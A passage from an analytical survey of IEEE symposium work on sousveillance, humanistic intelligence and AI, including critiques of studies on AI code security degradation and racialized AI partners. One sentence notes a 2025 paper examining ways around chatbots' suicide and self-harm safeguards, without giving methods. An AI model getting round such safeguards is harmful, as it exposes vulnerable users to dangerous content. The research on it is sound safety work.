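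But the same recorder can also serve other people's interests. Mann and colleagues themselves note that some cars give insurers and the police a record of where and how people drive. This is Danaher's other main objection, and it is stronger than the one about trust. The first careful driver to share records with an insurer gets a discount. Once enough drivers do it, the insurer can demand records from everyone, and people who are legally required to buy insurance can hardly refuse. Voluntary recording has then become surveillance, and the economic gain that Ali and Mann predicted may have caused the change.

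Their own example of a painter has the same weakness. The painter lets customers watch him work so they can see that he followed their instructions. This may be good advertising for a self-employed painter, but an employer could impose it on a whole workforce, which would be ordinary workplace surveillance. Danaher adds, more tentatively, that constant monitoring may make people worse at creative work.

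Ali and Mann also hoped that personal records would help people challenge officials who decide their cases on incomplete information. Danaher doubts that records would achieve much where the rules are vague or leave officials wide discretion. Records would still help someone whose case depends on a simple fact, such as whether an office received a form.

Ali and Mann don't appear to have answered any of this, although Mann's *Beyond the Metaverse* (2022) lists Danaher's 2014 essay among its references. His *Advancing Technology for Humanity and Earth (+Water+Air)* (2025) still cites the inevitability paper. The two sides agree more about which kind of society is desirable than about which is likely. Danaher compares four: one that allows both surveillance and sousveillance, one that allows neither, one that allows only surveillance and one that allows only sousveillance. He tentatively prefers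 the one that allows both, partly because he thinks authorities will never stop watching, but warns that it would not cure injustice or imbalances of power.

### The forecast and today's camera glasses

Ali and Mann's claim about what will happen "in the long run" has no date, so nothing that has happened since 2013 can refute it. Mann's predictions in *Eye Am a Camera* are easier to check. He expected that camera glasses would end McVeillance, that "no photography" signs would disappear or be widely ignored, and that people would be free to take cameras into cinemas and changing rooms.

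Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015. Ten years later, Meta, Facebook's owner, and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica were selling Ray-Ban camera glasses by the million. As Mann had predicted, they look much like ordinary glasses, though a small light comes on when the wearer films. Wearers haven't gained more freedom to film. Cinemas still forbid filming, changing rooms forbid cameras, and a shop can film its customers while telling them to put their own cameras away.

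Sales of the glasses are also weak evidence for Ali and Mann's economic mechanism. People mostly buy them for snapshots, music, calls and an AI assistant that can answer questions about what they are looking at. Hardly anyone buys them to hold a business partner to a promise. When a wearer asks the assistant about a picture, the picture goes to Meta. The 2013 definitions lack a good term for a camera that is worn by an ordinary person but can supply data to one of the largest companies in the world.

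Phones have done more for sousveillance than glasses have. Mann and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which a North Carolina police force demoted an officer who had told a lawyer driving for Uber that he couldn't record the police. In other areas, the weaker side still has few tools for watching the stronger one. *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (2024) extends the term to workers who collect data on their clients and on the platforms that give them jobs. Ali and Mann's 2013 argument should apply especially well to this market, because clients and platforms know far more than workers do, but researchers were still designing the tools eleven years later.

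### Humanistic intelligence

Minsky, Kurzweil and Mann also wrote a short paper for the symposium, *The Society of Intelligent Veillance*. Its central idea, humanistic intelligence, was Mann's and went back to the 1990s. *Humanistic Intelligence* (Mann, 1997) opens with a remark by the privacy campaigner Simon Davies that totalitarian governments keep their own affairs secret while exposing everyone else's.

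In *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*, Mann quotes the three authors' definition of humanistic intelligence. They say it arises when a person forms part of a computer's feedback loop, so that the two are "inextricably intertwined". In the same definition, they predict that once a wearable computer is as intelligent as a brain, the combination will be superhuman.

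Mann's diagram of the idea shows six flows of information. The person and the machine each sense the world and act on it, and each senses the other. *Sousveillant Cities and Media* uses a bicycle as the model case. It responds at once to the rider's feet and hands, and the rider immediately feels the response.

Mann calls the machine's sensing of the person "surveillance" and the person's sensing of the machine "sousveillance". He concludes that a machine that senses people without letting them sense it is only half a system. To show what this feels like, he built a light switch as an art installation in 2013, an example of what he calls "machines of malice". The switch responded after a random delay of three to five seconds and failed to respond to about one press in ten. People pressed it, saw nothing happen, pressed again and turned the light back off.

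The switch demonstrates well that people need prompt feedback to control a machine, although Mann adjusted it to be as frustrating as possible and reports no measurements of its users. It is less informative about surveillance, because a light switch has no authority over anyone, so its "surveillance" is not the kind that Ali and Mann defined. Being sensed by a switch or a bicycle lets a person control it, but being sensed by a camera in a streetlight gives them no control.

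Feedback is also different from openness to inspection. A small lamp confirming each press would make the switch much less frustrating without telling users any more about its wiring. Mann's complaint about a motion sensor whose maker had ground the numbers off the chips is a separate one about secrecy. *Sousveillant Cities and Media* gives a better reason for objecting to that secrecy. A manufacturer that alone understands a machine has a conflict of interest, so at least some outsiders should be able to find out how the machine works.

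Mann and colleagues apply this to AI, since machines increasingly do the watching, and ask whether people have a right to record and understand these machines. Recording what a machine does is fairly easy, but understanding it may be much harder than opening a motion sensor, because someone could have every number inside a trained neural network and still not know why it picked out a particular face.

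## Autonomous systems and AI at the symposia of 2016 to 2026

The symposium's programme included papers on AI for years before its theme mentioned the subject. Authors submitted papers on robots or learning machines under broader headings.

The theme of the 2016 symposium in Thiruvananthapuram was "Ethics and Pervasive Computing Technologies", according to IEEE SSIT. Pervasive computing means building computers into everyday objects and places, so the theme followed on from the sensors and worn cameras of 2013. Babu (2017), in *Disruptive Technologies, Ethics, and Global Development*, reports sessions on humanitarian technology, gender and the ethics of adopting new technology. He thought the meeting was important mainly because it introduced these subjects to IEEE members in Kerala, especially students and young professionals. He does not list AI among the topics. IEEE SSIT's *2018 IEEE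 International Symposium on Technology and Society* gives the theme of that year's meeting in Washington, DC, as "Technology, Ethics, and Policy", which was broad enough to include AI but did not mention it.

AI is much easier to find in the 2020 symposium. That year's theme was public interest technology, whose practitioners ask communities what they need before designing anything, according to IEEE SSIT's *IEEE ISTAS 2020 Public Interest Technology*. The field was new enough that the chair, Katina Michael, told ASU News in *Developing public interest technology for the future* (2020) that the organisers "were interested in the definitions". The proceedings index, dblp's *ISTAS 2020*, lists a paper by Yvette Pearson and Jason Borenstein on whether the pandemic might change the adoption of robots, and one by Trevor Robin Smith proposing a framework for deciding ethically which tasks to automate.

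Two other papers, listed in researchr's *ISTAS 2020*, were about machines that people can't fully understand, which pose a problem for Mann's right to inspect machines. Greg Adamson asked whether "non-transparent" AI could serve legal purposes. Nu Wang's "Black Box Justice" was about robot judges in China's courts. Such systems are hard to use in court because the losing side usually appeals by attacking the judge's reasons. If a system produces only a verdict, the losing side has no reasons to attack, however often the system's verdicts are correct.

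### IEEE's work on ethical design

Meanwhile, IEEE was working on the ethics of autonomous systems, machines that select and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Its main document was *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. It requires such systems to benefit people and the environment, "beyond simply reaching functional goals and addressing technical problems" (quoted in Schuelke-Leech, 2019). SSIT set up a standards committee to help put ethical and social concerns into technical standards.

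*Message from the Editors* (Love and Lodoen, 2023) describes some of the committee's projects. IEEE 7010 recommends ways to assess the ethics of using AI, and P7010.1, still a draft in 2023, applies it to companies' sustainability goals. P7011 covers rating the trustworthiness of news sources, and P7014 covers machines that imitate empathy. At the symposium, Randy Soper and three colleagues presented a 2020 paper on use cases for an ethics standard on "empathic technology".

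The principle in *Ethically Aligned Design* is too general to settle many disputes, so its practical value depends on these standards. Judging by two of Schuelke-Leech's examples, ethical standards probably do most for engineers who mean well but have overlooked someone. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. They knew this was illegal, so one more standard would hardly have stopped them. On the Boeing 737 Max, engineers used software to compensate for changes in the hardware and assumed that pilots wouldn't notice a difference. When a sensor failed, the plane didn't respond as the pilots expected. A standard requiring developers to tell operators what the software does might have helped.

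### AI in the theme, and out of it again

AI became the theme of the 2024 symposium in Puebla, Mexico. The organisers issued their call in late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. The version in Love and Lodoen's newsletter mentions plagiarism, lost manufacturing jobs, autonomous weapons, self-driving vehicles and false medical guidelines that cause a patient's death. It also mentions "inadvertent malicious use of AI", a contradiction in terms that matters a little because accidents and deliberate misuse need different remedies.

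The theme for 2025 was "AI Evolution and Revolution". In its announcement, *ISTAS 2025*, IEEE Region 6 asked how "we" should "guide and manage this revolution" to gain the benefits and minimise the risks. The wording takes the revolution for granted and invites papers on how to steer AI more than on whether to slow it down.

SSIT's list of symposia gives no theme for 2026, but IEEE SSIT's *Final Paper Submissions Deadline Extension to June 15, 2026* (2026) gives it as "Sustainable Technologies for Global Development". The meeting was scheduled for 14 to 16 October in Kovalam, near Thiruvananthapuram. One of the six tracks covered AI and big data. Another, on helping coastal regions adapt to climate change, suited the location in Kerala. Local chairs choose the theme, so the change is only weak evidence that SSIT's members had lost interest in AI.

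### What the 2025 proceedings contain

The contents list published by IEEE (2025) has 53 papers: 15 on ethics and governance, 11 on health, 8 on work, 8 on culture, 6 on general AI technology and 5 on the environment. These headings do not reliably show how much a paper has to do with society. Judging by the titles, at least 13 papers are ordinary technical work, mostly applications of machine learning. They include five of the 11 health papers: one on classifying Alzheimer's disease, one on predicting disease from gut microbes, one on analysing food from images and two on the molecular design of cancer treatments. Papers under other headings include ones on a malware detector, a dataset of fake Instagram accounts and the design of new porous materials.

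Other papers clearly do study those effects. Yan Xiao looked at how labels on music made jointly by people and AI affect what listeners are willing to pay. Annika Marie Schoene and Cansu Canca examined ways around chatbots' safeguards on suicide and self-harm. Krügel, Richter and Uhl (2025), in *Context-Dependency of Trust in AI-based Systems*, studied how trust in AI varies with the setting. A few titles fall in between, such as one on sewage overflows in Houston, which concerns both resource management and inequity.

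None of the 53 titles mentions losing control of AI systems or a catastrophe caused by them. The closest are two papers co-written by Nathaniel Kremer-Herman, one on giving moral reasoning to artificial agents in conflicts and the other on greed in "artificial moral agents". A paper can discuss a danger that its title leaves out, but at least one title would probably have mentioned these dangers if they had been a major concern of the contributors. The organisers didn't include them among their five areas either.

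### Security flaws in code that AI keeps revising

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, studied what happens to secure code when a language model repeatedly revises it. They started with ten C and Java programs, for tasks such as storing passwords and querying databases, in which experts and analysis tools had found no security flaws. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to change each program, then fed the result back with another request, ten times in all, without editing the code between rounds. They did this with four kinds of request, producing 40 chains of revisions and 400 versions of the code. Analysis tools and human reviewers checked every version.

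| What the requests asked for | Flaws | Critical flaws | Commonest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 | Concurrency, when tasks run at once (30.4%) |
| Speed and lower memory use | 124 | 37 | Memory safety (42.7%) |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 | Checking of input (29.8%) |
| Better security | 38 | 7 | Cryptography (21.1%) |

Versions from the first round had 2.1 flaws on average, and versions from the last three rounds had 6.2. These averages look too high for a total of 387 flaws in 400 versions, but they fit if the researchers counted each flaw only once in the total, however many rounds it survived. That would mean nearly ten distinct flaws per chain. The abstract reports a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds, but the paper doesn't give the counts behind it.

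Some of the changes were plainly bad. When asked to make a memory function faster, GPT-4o removed the function's bounds checks in the first round. When asked only to improve a database program, it had removed the separation between users' text and database commands by the second round, creating the same kind of weakness that Gasson's implant virus depended on.

Requests for better security led to 38 flaws over 100 revisions, about a quarter as many as requests for new features. Shukla and colleagues say that 27% of the security revisions made the code safer on balance, mostly in the first three rounds, and that some of these fixed obvious memory problems. This is odd, since the programs were supposed to start without flaws. Either GPT-4o was fixing flaws it had just introduced, or the original checks had missed some.

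Starting with flawless code also limits what the experiment can show, because the number of flaws could only stay at zero or rise. Most real code has flaws, so repeated revision might help it more. The study also doesn't compare GPT-4o with human programmers making the same changes. Concurrency errors were the most common flaw after requests for new features, but some of those requests asked for concurrent sessions, and a person adding them would probably have made some mistakes too.

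A 10% rise in code complexity went with a 14.3% rise in flaws. This link is plausible, but the regression behind it treats the 400 versions as independent, when most are revisions of another version in the set. The results are therefore less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

Shukla and colleagues recommend that a developer review the code after at most three rounds by the model alone. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but they didn't test it, because none of their chains included a human review. They tested only one model, which OpenAI released in 2024. The best models of late 2026 are much better programmers, and coding agents can run tests and security tools between edits, so the 2025 numbers shouldn't be applied to them.

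### Cooperating with an AI described as Black or White

Dulam and Dancy (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, asked whether people cooperate differently with an AI depending on whose behaviour they think it learned from. The study used a version of the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory in which two hunters can each settle for a small catch alone or get a much larger one if both take part.

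In the study's online game, a player and an AI partner tried to trap a pig on a small grid. Catching it together earned 25 points, leaving by an exit earned 5, and each move lost 1. Each player had 15 rounds, the first three for practice. The researchers told some players that the AI had learned by observing Black people, and others that it had learned by observing White people. Some players in each of these groups also saw one of two photographs. A control group was told only that the AI had learned from people. The partner was always the same simple path-finding program, which had not learned from anyone.

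Dulam and Dancy recruited 1,008 people in the United States and analysed the results of 935. The player's race had a significant effect on scores (p < .001), but the description of the AI by itself did not (p = .12). The two also interacted (p < .01), meaning that the description affected some groups of players differently from others. The published statistics imply that this interaction was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in scores.

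It is also unclear how far the scores measure cooperation. A player who trusts the AI but takes a clumsy route to the pig will score badly. Leaving by the exit is a more direct sign of refusing to cooperate, and players in every treatment group did that in only 9 to 12% of rounds.

The study's account of what players thought is harder to accept. Dulam and Dancy conclude that every group favoured the AI described as White, but they also report that White players found the AI slightly more cooperative when it was described as Black. They write in the abstract that Black players viewed the control group's AI negatively, but in the conclusion that Black players had positive opinions of the AI throughout. This seems to be because they count low scores as a negative reaction, even though a low score isn't an opinion.

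They also built a simulated player using ACT-R, a software framework that imitates human memory and decision-making. Its scores closely matched those of people who identified as Asian, mixed or other and played with an AI described as Black or White, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. For Black players, R² was below 0.5. The model chose its moves from the grid positions and the rewards, and its rules did not include race. A close match therefore shows that the model imitated play reasonably well, but does not explain why a racial description would change anyone's play.

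More recent experiments have used a real language model. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that people cooperated less in five games, including a stag hunt, when they knew ChatGPT had made the other side's decision, which they expected to be selfish. This supports the general idea that people's beliefs about a partner affect how they play, but the experiments didn't test racial descriptions. The result also doesn't contradict Dulam and Dancy, who told all their players that the partner was an AI.

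### What the invited speakers said in 2025

The invited speakers made much broader claims than those in the papers and gave less information for checking them. Kalai Ramea, co-founder of the company Planette, described taking its AI weather app to farmers in Dorze, Ethiopia. According to IEEE SSIT's *ISTAS25* (2025), she said the app was designed to forecast up to six months ahead. SSIT's report doesn't cover the forecasts' accuracy, which a farmer would need to know.

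Mei Lin Fung, who chairs SSIT's committee on sustainability, called for "new kinds of laws for data rights and digital rights". She compared the loss of personal data to the forced removal of Native Americans from their land after the Indian Removal Act of 1830, and blamed IEEE members, among others, for not paying attention.

Her demand is more convincing than the comparison. People driven off their land lose it, whereas a company can copy someone's data without taking the original. The harm comes from what the company does with the copy. Limits on collecting and using data would address that harm more directly than a property right, which people could sign away for a free app. Fung was right that engineers who handle data have something to contribute, since they know what a company can infer from it.

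Bob Friday, chief AI officer at the network equipment maker Juniper Networks, said that if AI automated 70% of work, what people do as work would shift. Nobody can check this hypothetical, because he gave no date and no evidence for the figure. He also predicted that middle-tier jobs, such as customer support, would be among the first to disappear, which is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. Yuan Lou, who works on AI in medicine, also expected job losses but called them "temporary pain". Whether they are temporary depends on how quickly people find other work, and that depends only partly on the adaptability Lou recommended.

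Friday also came closer to the subject of losing control than any of the paper titles did. He said that self-driving cars don't drive drunk, but that things get "a little more dicey" when AI systems "start talking to each other", according to IEEE SSIT's *ISTAS 2025 in Santa Clara, CA, “AI Evolution and Revolution” Wraps Up* (2025).

His comparison of language models with the brain was wrong. He said the models already have more neurons, 500 billion to a trillion artificial ones against about 100 billion in a human brain. The figure for the brain is roughly right, but the figures for the models are typical counts of parameters, the numbers that usually set how strongly one unit in the network affects another. A parameter is closer to a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, about 100 times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter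 model.

The gap is much wider when counted in neurons. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters but only about 4.7 million of the units that researchers usually call neurons, in 96 layers of 49,152 each. The brain has roughly 20,000 times as many. Neither count measures ability well, since language models with far fewer connections than a brain already do better than most people at many tasks.
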